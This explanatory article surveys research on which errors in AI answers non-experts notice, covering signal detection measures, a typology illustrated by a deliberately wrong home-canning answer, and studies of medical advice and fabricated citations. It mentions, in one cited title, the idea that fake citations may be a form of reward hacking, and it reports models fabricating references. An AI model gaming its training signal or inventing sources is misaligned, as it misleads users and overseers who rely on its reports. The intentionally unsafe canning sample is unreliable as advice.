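# Which errors in AI answers non-experts can and cannot catch

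## What it means for a non-expert to catch an error

People ask AI systems about medicine, law, mathematics and other subjects in which they have no training. Most of these systems are large language models, programs that learn from vast amounts of text to write fluent replies to almost any question. ChatGPT and the summaries above Google's search results both run on such models. Some of the replies are wrong, and the person who asked has to judge whether to believe them. AI companies depend on such judgments too, because they train and test their systems partly on them. Researchers in psychology, human-computer interaction and AI safety therefore study which mistakes people notice, which they miss, and why.

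OECD's *Google AI Overviews Spread Harmful Health Misinformation* (2026), an entry in a public register of AI incidents, describes dangerous recommendations for cancer and liver disease patients in Google's summaries. One summary advised people with pancreatic cancer to avoid high-fat foods. Most readers would see nothing wrong with that, because cutting down on fat is familiar health advice and the pancreas is involved in digestion. A dietitian who treats these patients would object at once. Pancreatic Cancer UK's *What diet should I eat with pancreatic cancer?* tells patients that the disease rules out no foods, and that those who have lost weight should eat full-fat milk, butter and other high-calorie foods and avoid low-fat products. They take more of their enzyme capsules with fattier meals, to do the digestive work their pancreas no longer does properly.

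That dietitian might be just as easily misled by an answer about capital gains tax. A non-expert here is a person without trained knowledge of the field an answer belongs to, so a surgeon is a non-expert in contract law. Some studies therefore measure expertise field by field. *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026) records how much participants say they have studied physics, logic, probability theory, ethics and public policy, each separately. People's own accounts also suggest that catching errors depends on knowing the field. The computer engineering students in *AI Hallucination from Students' Perspective* (2026) mostly noticed errors in coding and technical topics. Gaba, Wall and colleagues (2025), in *Bias, Accuracy, and Trust*, interviewed 25 ChatGPT users, most of whom thought they could generally spot a wrong answer, especially on a subject they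 knew. These accounts are limited because people can't report errors they never noticed.

A person catches an error when they judge a particular wrong answer to be wrong, for a reason that would not equally lead them to reject right answers. *What Do People Actually Want From AI?* (2026) contains two contrasting conversations. In one, an expert in Italian comics questioned a chatbot until it invented something the expert could recognise as false. In the other, a user asked about the safety of COVID vaccines and dismissed factually correct replies as propaganda. This user would presumably have dismissed a wrong reply too, but that would not have counted as catching an error. One of the people Gaba and colleagues interviewed sometimes suspected an error because the wording was weird. Whether that counts depends on whether weird wording is more common in wrong answers.

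### From suspicion to action

To avoid the consequences of a wrong answer, a reader has to suspect that something may be wrong, check the answer against knowledge or a source, conclude from the result that it is wrong, and act on that conclusion. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) divides human oversight of AI systems along similar lines. An overseer must have access to the relevant cues, notice them and interpret them correctly, and must also have the authority, skill and practical means to intervene.

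Most readers miss the error in the pancreatic cancer summary because they don't suspect one. An easy look-up check would reveal it. The charity's page takes only a short search to find and no medical training to read, but a patient who sees nothing odd in the summary has no particular reason to search.

Even experts can notice an error without acting on it. In *EduPanel* (2026), experts rated teaching videos and then saw an AI judge's ratings, some of which the researchers had deliberately made wrong. The experts agreed with the planted errors much less than with the AI's correct ratings, so they often recognised that something was wrong. Yet they revised their own ratings in only 21% of the cases with a planted error and 17% of the cases without one. Leaving a rating alone is a sensible response to bad advice, but because the two rates are so close, it is hard to infer from the revisions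 what the experts had noticed.

### Missing knowledge and missing attention

A reader who misses an error has reached a competence limit if they lack the knowledge to recognize it, however carefully they look. They have reached a vigilance limit if they could have caught it by looking more closely. The tools available can move an error from one group to the other. A search engine, for example, makes catching the error in the dietary advice mainly a matter of vigilance, when it would otherwise be beyond most people's competence.

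Psychologists were studying how people miss errors long before chatbots, using questions such as "How many animals of each kind did Moses take on the Ark?" Most people answer two, including people who know that the ark was Noah's. Speckmann and Unkelbach (2020), in *Moses, money, and multiple-choice*, gave 200 people online 40 trivia questions, half of which contained a false detail of this kind. They warned participants that some questions were impossible to answer and included that as a response option every time. Afterwards they tested who knew the correct details. Participants fell for the false version 52% of the time even on questions where they knew the correct detail.

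Incentives make people more attentive, though less than one might expect. In a further experiment with 315 students, Speckmann and Unkelbach paid one group 30 cents for each correct response and deducted 30 cents for each wrong one, for a maximum of €12. This group fell for about 8.1 of the 20 distorted questions, 16% fewer than the 9.6 in the group without incentives. Bottoms, Eslick and Marsh (2010), in *Memory and the Moses illusion*, found that people also caught more errors when errors were more common.

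People trained in a field still miss some errors in it. In *Expertise effects in the Moses illusion*, Cantor and Marsh (2017) tested graduate students in biology and history on questions from both subjects. The students caught more errors in their own subject but still missed some, even when the errors were in bold and underlined.

An experiment in *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati, 2026) is the better example of a competence limit. The researchers showed high school graduates AI answers to problems from a very hard Indian engineering entrance exam. The participants knew enough mathematics, physics and chemistry to follow the problems but too little to solve them. Each saw eight answers, four of them wrong, and earned 25 cents for every answer judged correctly. Those who saw only the question and the answer were right 53.8% of the time,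 compared with the 50% expected from guessing. This shows that people with a reason to try can stay close to chance, although the experiment cannot show what effect the money had, because everyone could earn it.

Warnings, payment and extra time all act on a reader's attention, so there is little reason to expect them to supply knowledge the reader lacks. A general warning doesn't identify what is wrong, and it may not even make the reader more cautious. In *The Transparency Trap* (2026), disclaimers on AI-generated information did not substantially reduce trust or perceived correctness, and some participants took them as a sign of honesty. Participants rated the influence of a banner at the top of the page about the same as that of no disclaimer (3.11 against 3.12).

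Financial incentives have had mixed results. Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025), in *Human-AI Complementarity*, a Google DeepMind study, asked people recruited online to check the facts in AI-written sentences, and found no significant overall gain from a bonus for accuracy. But in *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (2026), where the AI's advice was usually wrong, participants who were offered money consulted and followed the advice less often and were more accurate. Access to the AI had nearly eliminated participants' willingness to leave a question unanswered, and the money barely restored it. Incentives plausibly help people who have something better to rely on, such as their own knowledge or a source. Similarly, extra time probably helps readers who use it to look things up, but does little for those who reread the same unfamiliar paragraph.

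A course in nutrition would let the reader recognise the bad dietary advice, but a person can have such knowledge and fail to use it, as the graduate students did.

### Hits, false alarms and discrimination

Suppose an AI system gives 100 answers, of which 10 are wrong. A reader flags 6 of the 10 wrong answers and 18 of the 90 right ones. The hit rate, the share of wrong answers flagged, is 60%. The false alarm rate, the share of right answers flagged, is 20%. Only a quarter of the reader's flags (6 of 24) are correct. Right answers so outnumber wrong ones that even a modest false alarm rate produces many mistaken flags.

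A second reader flags 6 of the 10 wrong answers and 54 of the 90 right ones. The hit rate is again 60%, so a study that reported only the share of errors caught would rate the two readers equally. But the second reader also flags 60% of the right answers, and would have done as well by picking 60 answers at random.

What separates the two readers is discrimination, meaning how well a person tells wrong answers from right ones. Its usual measure comes from signal detection theory, a framework from the psychology of perception that Langer, Baum and Schlicker (2024), in *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems*, apply to people looking for inaccurate and unfair AI outputs. The theory assumes that each answer gives the reader some amount of evidence of error, and that the reader flags it when the evidence passes a threshold. The measure, written d′ and pronounced "d-prime", is the distance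 between the average evidence from wrong answers and from right ones, in units of the spread within each group. *Sensitivity or Criterion?* (2026) gives the standard formula:

d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false alarm rate)

Here z converts a proportion into a position on the bell curve, measured in standard deviations from the middle. For the first reader, z(0.60) is 0.25 and z(0.20) is −0.84, so d′ is about 1.1. For the second reader, the two terms are equal, so d′ is zero. A reader with a d′ of 1.1 and no leaning towards either verdict would judge about 71% of answers correctly if half of them were wrong.

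| | Wrong answers flagged (of 10) | Right answers flagged (of 90) | d′ | Share of flags that are correct | Correct verdicts (of 100) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First reader | 6 | 18 | 1.1 | 25% | 78 |
| Second reader | 6 | 54 | 0 | 10% | 42 |
| Someone who accepts everything | 0 | 0 | no discrimination | no flags | 90 |

The same theory measures the threshold separately, as the criterion, which helps explain why financial incentives can help less than expected. *LLMs as Signal Detectors* (2026) notes that in experiments on human perception, changing the payoffs moves an observer's criterion but does not change the underlying capacity. A reader who stands to lose money by accepting a wrong answer may simply flag more answers, both right and wrong. Hits and false alarms then both rise, while d′ stays the same.

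Measured values of d′ can be very low. In a study by Palod and colleagues, paid participants who saw no explanation flagged about 47% of the wrong answers and 39% of the right ones, which works out at a d′ of roughly 0.2. The value can even be negative. In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025), participants who saw neither explanations nor sources agreed with 78.2% of the wrong answers and 67.2% of the right ones, a d′ of about −0.3. The researchers had chosen questions that most people get wrong, and they caution against generalising from the result. Still, when a question involves a popular misconception, people can find a false answer more convincing than a true one.

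### What studies often measure instead

Many experiments on people and AI report measures that are related to error-catching but distinct from it, most commonly trust ratings. These usually concern the system as a whole, and a person can trust a system a great deal and still notice a particular mistake. Whether trust helps also depends on whether the answer is right. In *The Decision to Verify* (2026), participants who trusted the chatbot more were more accurate when it was right and less accurate when it was wrong. Lowering trust across the board would therefore help with wrong answers and hurt with right ones, and trust ratings alone would not show whether anyone had become better at telling them apart.

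Willingness to follow advice is another substitute measure. It covers only the last of the four steps, and the earlier ones can only be guessed from it. A patient might ignore the low-fat advice because they like butter, or follow it despite some doubt because a relative insisted.

In a separate group of studies, people guess whether a text or a conversation partner is an AI or a human. These studies may also report d′, so they can be mistaken for studies of error detection. *Socially fluent AI decouples conversational signals from source identity in online interaction* (2026) counts a hit when a participant correctly identifies an AI teammate. A participant could do this perfectly without knowing whether anything the teammate said was true.

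### The case for accepting everything

The first reader has a real ability to tell right answers from wrong ones. Yet in the last row of the table, that reader gives 78 correct verdicts, while a person who accepts every answer without reading it gives 90. Accepting everything is always possible and takes no effort, so it is a natural baseline. If an AI system is right 75% of the time, a checker has to be right more often than that to add anything by this count. Palod and colleagues made half of their answers wrong because, with a nearly perfect system, people who trust everything look like good judges.

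Jain and colleagues built an AI fact-checker that gave the correct verdict on 87.7% of 1,918 sentences. Their human participants, who could search the web, averaged 75.1%, or 80.6% when the researchers took the majority verdict on each sentence. On these figures, the baseline of copying the AI's verdicts would have been more accurate than the participants' own checking.

The baseline treats all mistakes as equally harmful, but they seldom are. In the worked example, the first reader stops 6 wrong answers but also rejects 18 right ones, so checking is worthwhile if letting an error through does more than three times the harm of a needless rejection. That may well be true for cancer treatment but surely isn't for film recommendations. An overall average can also hide cases where people are useful. On the 280 sentences where the AI fact-checker was least confident, its accuracy fell to 60.5%,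 while the majority verdict of Jain and colleagues' participants was correct 71.3% of the time.

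## Errors sorted by the knowledge needed to see them

A single hit rate averages over mistakes of very different difficulty. Suppose someone in Denver asks an AI system how to preserve green beans in glass jars, and gets this invented answer:

> Pack the beans into clean jars with salted water, close the lids, and boil the jars in a deep pan for 30 minutes. Boiling-water canning is an approved method of home preserving, and the US Department of Agriculture explains it in its leaflet *Jarred Beans the Easy Way*. When the 45 minutes are up, take the jars out and drop each one on a hard floor to test the seal. The beans will keep for years. Food in a sealed jar goes bad only if something grows in it. Boiling kills bacteria and the lid keeps new ones out, so nothing inside can grow.

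The answer contains six errors, and each calls for a different check.

| Kind of error | Example in the answer | What a reader needs to see it |
|---|---|---|
| Conflict with common knowledge | Dropping glass jars on a hard floor | Everyday experience |
| Conflict within the answer | 30 minutes of boiling, then 45 | Careful reading |
| Fabrication or misquotation | The leaflet, which does not exist | A search or a source |
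| True statement misapplied | Boiling-water canning, which suits jam and pickles but not beans | Knowing which differences between cases matter |
| Omission | No mention of Denver's altitude | Knowing what a complete answer contains |
| Faulty step in an argument | Boiling kills bacteria, so nothing left could grow | Knowing enough to test each step |

The bacteria that cause botulism, a rare and sometimes fatal poisoning, form spores that survive boiling and can grow in a sealed jar. Acid stops the spores from growing, so boiling is enough for jam and pickles. Green beans contain too little acid, so they need a pressure canner, which heats them well above the normal boiling point. The argument at the end of the answer fails because it accounts for living bacteria but not their spores. Water boils at a lower temperature in Denver than at sea level, so canning instructions need adjusting for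 altitude.

The misapplied statement, the omission and the faulty step are subtle errors, meaning they contradict nothing a non-expert knows and leave the answer reading like a correct one. Looking up the leaflet would expose that error, but it is just as hard to notice for a reader who doesn't search for it.

### Telling neighbouring kinds apart

A reader can tell a conflict with common knowledge from a conflict within the answer by reading the suspect sentence by itself. Advice to drop jars on the floor still sounds wrong, while "boil the jars for 30 minutes" sounds fine until the reader sees that the answer also says 45 minutes. The reader can confirm that conflict from the answer alone, but needs outside information to confirm a fabrication.

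An error is a misapplied truth if looking up the statement exactly as it stands confirms it. A search for the leaflet finds nothing, but a search for boiling-water canning shows that it is an approved method, so the reader is wrongly reassured. Asking whether the method is safe for green beans would expose the mistake, but the reader must first suspect that the type of food matters.

An omission is an error that adding a sentence would fix. The missing advice about altitude is an omission, because adding it would complete the answer if the rest were right. The instruction to boil the beans is a different kind of error, because it has to be removed. When a missing fact breaks an inference, as the fact about spores does here, the error counts as a faulty step. A reader can find a faulty step by accepting everything before the conclusion and checking whether the conclusion must then be true.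 A mathematical proof with one invalid line is the clearest example.

Ordinary wrong facts and invented court cases belong with fabrications and misquotations, because the same kind of check reveals them. The Decoder's *Google's AI Overviews are correct nine out of ten times, study finds* gives typical examples from Google's summaries. One gave the Bob Marley Museum's opening year as 1987 instead of 1986. Another misidentified the river west of Goldsboro, North Carolina, although Google's system had found the right tourism website.

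### How often people catch each kind

*Critical or Compliant?* (Park, Deng and colleagues, 2025) compared several kinds of error. The researchers showed each of 800 online workers a picture with a short moral scenario and an AI's step-by-step reasoning about whether the behaviour was acceptable. Some of the reasoning was sound, and the rest contained a contradiction, an invented detail or a gap that the researchers had planted. They asked whether the reasoning contained a factual or logical error. Participants flagged 69.0% of the contradictions, 66.3% of the invented details and 39.4% of the gaps, against 15.5% of the sound reasoning. These rates give a sensitivity (d′) of about 1.5 for contradictions, 1.4 for invented details and 0.7 for gaps.

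People would probably catch an error like a fake reference less often than participants caught invented details, because participants had the picture and the scenario in front of them and could quickly compare the reasoning with its source. The gaps were missing premises or steps in an argument, so they are a mixture of omissions and faulty steps. They were also the most common flaw Park and colleagues found in the unedited reasoning of six AI models.

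Omissions are hard even for trained people to catch, because nothing in the text points to what is missing and the reader has to recall it from memory. *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (2026), which concerns AI-written clinical notes, cites an experiment in which physicians who reviewed notes without the source document caught only about a quarter to a third of the planted omissions. AI reviewers have the same weakness. In *Judging Is Not Enumerating* (2026), AI models looked for mistakes in lists of correct answers that researchers had altered. The models caught 71–86% of the wrong items added, but only 10–15% of the correct items removed.

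### Slight and gross errors, with and without a search

*Catch Me if You Search* (Nahar, Lee and colleagues, 2025) varied how wrong an answer was and whether readers had search results to check it against. Three AI models (GPT-4, Gemini 1.5 Pro and Llama 3.1) wrote genuine, slightly wrong and very wrong answers to general questions. Each of 560 people in the United States rated nine answers, three of each kind, from 1 (completely inaccurate) to 5 (completely accurate). One group saw only the questions and answers, a second also saw screenshots of Google's top three results, and a third ran their own searches, starting from a ready-made query that they could change.

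| Average accuracy rating (1–5) | Genuine | Slightly wrong | Very wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| No search results | 3.98 | 3.66 | 3.01 |
| Google results supplied | 3.99 | 3.37 | 2.65 |
| Own search | 4.16 | 3.42 | 2.63 |

Participants without search results rated slightly wrong answers only 0.32 points below genuine ones. Among those who searched for themselves, the gap widened to 0.74, but slightly wrong answers still averaged 3.42, on the accurate side of the midpoint. Participants who were given search results rated wrong answers about as low as those who searched for themselves. Only those who did their own search rated genuine answers higher than the group without results did.

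Participants also rated their confidence in each judgment. Those without search results were least confident about slightly wrong answers (3.53, against 3.91 for genuine and 3.74 for very wrong ones). Some may have sensed a problem they couldn't identify.

The researchers measured how much participants liked thinking hard, which psychologists call need for cognition. People who scored high on it gave very wrong answers lower ratings than others did, but they did no better with slightly wrong ones, and they were still more confident than others. We would expect this if readers often lack the knowledge to notice slight errors.

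*Fakes of Varying Shades* (Nahar, Seo and colleagues, 2024) describes an earlier experiment that tested warnings instead of searches. It used answers from GPT-3.5, an older model behind ChatGPT. In one case, the right answer was white, the slightly wrong one was "pale violet hue", and the very wrong one was neon green, with an added story about a secret kept by space agencies. The 419 participants rated 18 answers each, and about half of them saw a warning with every answer that it might be inaccurate.

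Participants without the note flagged 25% of the slightly wrong answers and 48% of the very wrong ones, while those with it flagged 32% and 57%. Average ratings of genuine answers hardly differed (3.98 without the note and 4.00 with it), so the warning seems to have helped people tell wrong answers from genuine ones a little better, not just made them more suspicious. It worked better than the disclaimers in *The Transparency Trap*, perhaps because the answers to these general questions contained more errors that people could catch by paying attention. When asked why they had judged answers false, 71% of participants mentioned unverifiable claims, 58% logical errors and 58% a lack of common sense. Non-experts can apply all of these criteria, at least roughly.

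Groups without help gave genuine answers the same average rating, 3.98, in both experiments. But they found wrong answers more believable in the later one, where the average rose from 3.29 to 3.66 for slight errors and from 2.56 to 3.01 for gross ones. Newer models may write more convincing falsehoods, but the researchers also changed the models' instructions, which could explain the difference.

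Both experiments probably make checking look easier than it is in specialised fields. The researchers asked general-knowledge questions and left out obscure topics. In the 2025 experiment, about nine in ten sets of search results contained a correct answer. Searches on specialist questions may return correct answers less often, and poor results can raise people's confidence in a wrong answer. Everyone in the third group had to search, whereas ordinary users must first decide to. The models also wrote the errors on request, so these may differ from the errors models make in normal use.

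### What specialists notice

In *An Expert Schema for Evaluating Large Language Model Errors*, Martin-Boyle, Humphreys and colleagues (2026) built an AI system that answered questions about scientific papers and had the people who knew those papers best, their own authors, judge the answers. From 68 answers they developed a scheme that now has 20 error patterns in seven categories: incorrect answers, hallucinations, incomplete answers, misread questions, poor synthesis across papers, formatting issues and system failures. Ten more scientists, from NASA's Langley Research Center, then tested the scheme on papers they had written.

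Many of the errors would look normal to a non-expert. When asked about "BVI noise", the system expanded the abbreviation as "Boundary Value Problem" and based its explanation on that, but BVI stands for Blade Vortex Interaction. Another answer said a diffractive optic works by a combination of reflection, refraction, absorption and diffraction. The expert objected that such devices work by diffraction, as their name suggests. A reader who had some reason to doubt either answer might find the mistake by searching.

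Other errors were not false statements. One scientist asked how diffractive optics are made and instead received a mostly true account of their properties and uses. Asked about the limitations of a modelling approach, the system discussed computational demands and complexity but left out the paper's central point, that the number of data combinations grows exponentially, which makes those demands a problem. A reader would need to know the paper to notice the omission.

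The study did not test laypeople, but a specialist in language technology, who was not an expert in the papers' subjects, reviewed the same 68 answers as the scientists. Of the 49 labels they used to describe what they saw, 20 were used by both, 14 only by the technology specialist and 15 only by the scientists. For an answer about tests of a microphone array, the technology specialist noted missing information, while the scientist noted more precisely that the answer got the sequence of tests wrong.

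Ten scientists judging AI answers about their own papers did badly at a check that anyone could have made. Without a checklist, all ten noticed misinterpretations and eight noticed that an answer had missed the main point, but only one reported invented citation details, after coming across errors in their own name. With a checklist, eight found such errors, by the study's count. The knowledge that a check requires therefore doesn't determine how often people make it. The scientists missed fabrications because they weren't vigilant enough, although they caught errors that most people don't know enough to see.

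The sample was small and came from science and engineering at one institution. The system also ran on Mixtral-8x7B, an older and fairly small model, so the frequency of each error is weak evidence of how often current systems make it.

### Two hard cases

An answer that conflicts with common knowledge may be wrong, but common knowledge is only what nearly everyone believes, and some of it is false. For example, some pancreatic cancer patients should eat butter, and a reader who rejects that advice only because it contradicts common knowledge mistakes a correct answer for an error. In fields where the facts are often counterintuitive, quickly looking up a claim is more reliable than judging it by whether it sounds wrong.

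A real citation that does not support its claim is harder to classify. Fan, Delsad and colleagues (2026), in *HalluHard*, give the example of an AI-written claim that SimpleQA, a set of factual test questions, covers time-sensitive knowledge. The cited paper exists and the citation is accurate, but SimpleQA's creators required answers that do not change over time. Catching this misquotation takes no special training, because the paper states the requirement plainly, but a reader who checks only that the paper exists will miss it.

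Other sources are much harder to use. Two postgraduate students took around ten hours to check about 120 claims for Fan and colleagues because they had to understand the academic papers first. An answer can also cite a true statement but misapply it, for example by using a study of children to answer a question about an adult patient. To catch that error, the reader has to judge whether the study applies to the patient.

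Many people don't open the source. *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* (2026) cites a survey in which 87% of researchers claimed to always verify AI-generated citations, but 42% copied reference entries without checking them.

### Whether the mix of errors is changing

A common view, expressed in Axios' *AI is still getting things wrong, more confidently than ever* (May 2026), is that AI tools may be hallucinating less but convincing errors still slip past users. Factual accuracy has improved. On AA-Omniscience, a test of factual recall run by the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis, the top accuracy score was 57% in spring 2026. Later that year, the firm listed Claude Fable 5.1 at 68%. These scores don't show whether the remaining errors are subtler. The idea that absurd advice and self-contradictions are disappearing still rests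 largely on impressions, because the measurements below cover only fabrications and unsupported claims.

The best evidence of a shift comes from systems that can search the web. Fan and colleagues asked AI models difficult questions and checked whether each cited source existed as described and whether it supported the claim. On research questions, web search cut the rate of bad references from 38.6% to 7.0% for Claude Opus 4.5 and from 28.1% to 6.4% for GPT-5.2. The rate of claims that the source did not support fell by a smaller proportion, from 83.9% to 29.5% and from 73.8% to 51.6%. Unsupported claims went from two to three times as common as bad references to four to eight times as common, so a larger share of the remaining errors were ones that a reader can catch only by reading the source.

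Without web search, models still invent many references. In *Biomedical Reference Generation Remains Unreliable across 26 Large Language Models*, Topaz, Zhang and colleagues (2026) asked models to supply a missing reference for passages from biomedical papers. The models fabricated 55.4% of their responses overall, and the five released in 2026 fabricated 35.3% of theirs. *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?* (2026) cites earlier figures of 55% for GPT-3.5 and 18% for GPT-4, but the tests differ too much to compare the figures directly.

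Topaz and colleagues also found a less visible error. Claude Sonnet 4.5 named a real paper with a working identifier in 76.6% of its responses, but listed the authors correctly in only 28.7% of those that could be scored. Models typically got the first author right and invented the others. A reader who searched for the title would find the paper and might not check further. The later Claude Opus 4.6 named real papers about as often (77.6%) and got the authors right in 78.7% of them, so this error can also become rarer as models improve.

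In a test that the AI company Oumi ran for the *New York Times*, Google's summaries became more accurate but harder to check after Google introduced a newer model. Oumi used more than 4,000 factual questions. The Decoder reports that the share of correct answers rose from 85% to 91%. But among the correct answers, the share that the linked sources did not fully support rose from 37% to 56%. An unsupported statement may well be true, but the reader can't confirm it by following the link. Google objected that the questions were unrepresentative and contained errors. Oumi used AI to rate the answers, and people checked a small sample of the ratings.

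Some newer models fabricate more references than older ones. *ResearchMath-14K* (2026) compared four pairs of older and newer open models on research mathematics, without internet access. The share of fake references rose from 10.2% to 20.1% for DeepSeek's models and from 5.3% to 13.8% for Kimi's. It stayed about level in one pair of Qwen models and fell from 22.2% to 14.7% in the other. The newer models also cited so much more that the number of fake references per response rose in all four pairs. The researchers suspect that models trained with search tools learn to cite sources routinely and keep doing so when they can't search.

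## Which errors in medical advice the public catches

*The Invisible Risks of AI-Generated Health Information* (DeVerna, Yan and colleagues, 2026) reports that about a third of US adults were using AI for health information or advice by March 2026. Few of them have medical training, but most people know something about illness from having been ill or looking after others, so they can often do better than guess.

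In *But it sounded confident*, Denecke and Gabarron (2026) asked 115 people, mostly from Germany, the United Kingdom and Switzerland, to judge 15 short chatbot replies to common medical complaints. An AI tool wrote two accurate replies and one inaccurate reply for each of five complaints. Participants rated on a seven-point scale whether they thought the advice was accurate. If any disagreement counts as a rejection, they rejected 57.9% of the inaccurate replies and 13.6% of the accurate ones. This gives a sensitivity (d′) of about 1.3, far above the figure of about 0.2 for the high school graduates who judged answers to engineering entrance problems. The results varied a good deal by complaint.

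| Complaint | Rejected the inaccurate reply | Accepted the inaccurate reply | Rejected the accurate replies | d′ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heartburn | 76.5% | 11.3% | 12.2% | 1.9 |
| Child with high fever | 71.3% | 17.4% | 23.5% | 1.3 |
| Rash | 58.3% | 21.7% | 11.7% | 1.4 |
| Chest pain | 41.7% | 27.0% | 7.8% | 1.2 |
| Headache with visual disturbance | 41.7% | 35.7% | 12.6% | 0.9 |

Participants caught many of the wrong replies about the child's fever partly because they were suspicious of fever replies in general. They also rejected almost a quarter of the accurate ones, so they told right from wrong hardly better than they did for chest pain. The difference between heartburn and headache is more meaningful, because participants rejected accurate replies on those two topics about equally often.

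### The wording of the best and worst caught replies

The inaccurate heartburn reply told the user to "just ignore it" and claimed that "Heartburn is never dangerous". A reader can see that this is wrong without knowing what heartburn can lead to. Almost any symptom can sometimes be dangerous, and few people have heard a doctor recommend ignoring one that bothers them. Errors that conflict with common knowledge in this way are the easiest for non-experts to see.

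The inaccurate headache reply was "It's probably just eye strain or dehydration. Try resting and drinking more water". Eye strain and dehydration do cause headaches, and rest and water are harmless. The reply is dangerous because it omits that a headache with disturbed vision can also be a sign of a stroke or another emergency. It also includes no question about how suddenly the headache began and no advice on when to get help. Readers can notice these omissions only if they already know that disturbed vision makes a headache more worrying.

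Tone may have mattered too, since the three inaccurate replies that people rejected most were confident and the other two were tentative. It is hard to call a reply inaccurate when it only claims that something is "probably" the cause. But each complaint had only one inaccurate reply, so the effects of tone and topic can't be separated.

Participants in Denecke and Gabarron's study detected false reassurance more easily about heartburn than about chest pain. Denecke and Gabarron suggest the opposite, that people detect it more easily when a condition is widely known to be dangerous, as chest pain is, than when it is ambiguous, as heartburn is. The order of the replies, which was the same for everyone, might explain the result. If it followed the published numbering, the chest pain reply was the first inaccurate one and the heartburn reply the fourth, by which point participants may have learned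 to expect bad advice.

That order would also have put each inaccurate reply between two accurate ones about the same complaint. Just before the inaccurate reply about chest pain, participants would have read an accurate one that warned of a possible heart attack and told the user to call emergency services. Real patients seldom have a correct answer next to the wrong one, so they might be worse at spotting errors.

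Denecke and Gabarron used standard medical knowledge to decide which replies were accurate, and no clinician checked their decisions. This probably matters little for a reply as bad as the one about heartburn, but it matters more for the supposed false alarms. Nearly 30% of participants rejected one of the "accurate" fever replies, and some of them may have been right to do so.

The study also found no significant link between self-rated health literacy and trust in the replies. Medical knowledge may still help people judge them. Participants rated only their confidence in understanding health information, and 109 of the 115 were at least somewhat confident. The analysis also averaged trust across all 15 replies. A knowledgeable person should trust accurate replies more and inaccurate ones less, and these differences can cancel out in the average.

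People can protect themselves from an error they don't catch by seeking a second opinion. After the inaccurate chest pain reply, 87.8% said they would do so, as did 73.9% after the headache reply. But they were stating intentions about imagined symptoms, and someone with a real headache at night might well try the water first. *Mapping applications and evaluations of LLM-enabled AI chatbots for health purposes*, a review of the field, finds the same weakness in other studies of whether people would follow a chatbot's advice.

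### Mediocre answers that read well

The AI tool in that study was asked to write errors, whereas *People over trust AI-generated medical responses* (Shekar, Pataranutaporn and colleagues, 2024) used answers in which a model had made its own mistakes. The researchers took 150 questions from HealthTap, a website where registered doctors answer patients, and had GPT-3, a predecessor of the models behind ChatGPT, answer them too. Four physicians rated whether each AI answer was accurate, using "yes", "maybe" or "no". From these ratings, the researchers chose 30 high-accuracy and 30 low-accuracy AI answers, and added 30 doctors' answers.

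In the main experiment, 96 people each read ten of these questions with their answers, without knowing who or what had written them.

| | AI, high accuracy | AI, low accuracy | Doctors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of answers judged valid | 95% | 87% | 81% |
| Trustworthiness (1–5) | 4.26 | 4.06 | 3.85 |
| Would follow the advice (1–5) | 4.00 | 3.85 | 3.68 |
| Would seek medical attention (1–5) | 3.56 | 3.66 | 3.42 |

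Participants found the low-accuracy AI answers about as valid as the doctors' answers and were at least as inclined to follow them. This is less alarming because the doctors' answers were poorly presented. One about taping an athlete's fingers, for example, is full of typing errors, and participants found the doctors' answers harder to understand than either kind of AI answer. Six other physicians who judged the answers without knowing their source found no significant difference in accuracy between the AI's answers as a whole and the doctors', so laypeople were not necessarily wrong to rate them similarly.

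Comparing the two kinds of AI answer is a more useful way to measure error-catching. Participants called 13% of the low-accuracy answers invalid, against 5% of the high-accuracy ones, a d′ of about 0.5. But an answer counted as low-accuracy even if three physicians said "maybe" and the fourth said "yes", so some of these answers may have contained no definite error. The experiment is therefore better evidence that people seldom object to mediocre medical advice than that they miss clear mistakes.

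In one of the questions, a patient asked whether lung reduction surgery would fix subcutaneous emphysema, which is air trapped under the skin. The doctor said no, explaining that the air usually comes from a collapsed lung and that the treatment is a drainage tube between the ribs. GPT-3 said the surgery might improve the condition but was not guaranteed to. Without the doctor's answer for comparison, a layperson could easily mistake GPT-3's caution for good judgment.

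*Faithful or Just Plausible?* (Afolabi, Afolabi and colleagues, 2026) tested three newer models, ChatGPT-5, Claude Opus 4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, on 30 questions from a Reddit forum where people ask doctors for advice. Five physicians and ten laypeople rated all 90 answers from 1 to 5 without knowing which model had written them.

| Average rating (1–5) | ChatGPT-5 | Claude Opus 4.1 | Gemini 2.5 Pro |
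|---|---|---|---|
| Physicians: medical accuracy | 4.03 | 3.65 | 3.49 |
| Physicians: completeness | 4.19 | 3.24 | 2.98 |
| Laypeople: trustworthiness | 3.98 | 3.91 | 3.83 |
| Laypeople: clear steps to take | 4.36 | 3.87 | 3.65 |
| Laypeople: ease of understanding | 3.83 | 4.03 | 4.20 |

Physicians' accuracy ratings differed by 0.54 points between the best and worst model, but laypeople's trust ratings differed by only 0.15. The laypeople did notice that ChatGPT gave clearer steps to take. But their trust did not reliably reflect the accuracy of individual answers. It rose with the physicians' accuracy ratings for Gemini's answers (a correlation of 0.47) but not for ChatGPT's (0.03). Among ChatGPT's answers, laypeople also tended to find the more accurate ones harder to understand.

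This study is very small, with only ten laypeople. They were about 25 years old on average and were all students or graduates. The physicians agreed with each other only moderately. Afolabi and colleagues did not ask the laypeople about accuracy, so the trust ratings only indirectly indicate which errors they would have caught. The laypeople also had few invented facts to catch, because the physicians flagged them in fewer than 1% of their ratings of any model. The models differed most in completeness, and an incomplete answer can still look trustworthy.

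*Generative AI, Health Misinformation, and Medical Deepfakes* describes an earlier test of ChatGPT-4 in which experts and non-experts judged 94 answers to incomplete questions. The researchers had designed the questions to imitate how people try to diagnose themselves. The two groups agreed on only 34% of the answers.

### Right answers that never reach the patient

In all these studies, people judged finished answers. A patient who consults a chatbot must also describe the problem, and may have to choose between several possibilities in its reply. *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (Bean, Payne and colleagues, 2026) tested the whole process with 1,298 adults in the United Kingdom. Participants read up to two of ten medical scenarios and imagined that they were at home with the symptoms. They chose one of five courses of action, from looking after themselves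 to calling an ambulance, and named the medical conditions they had based that choice on.

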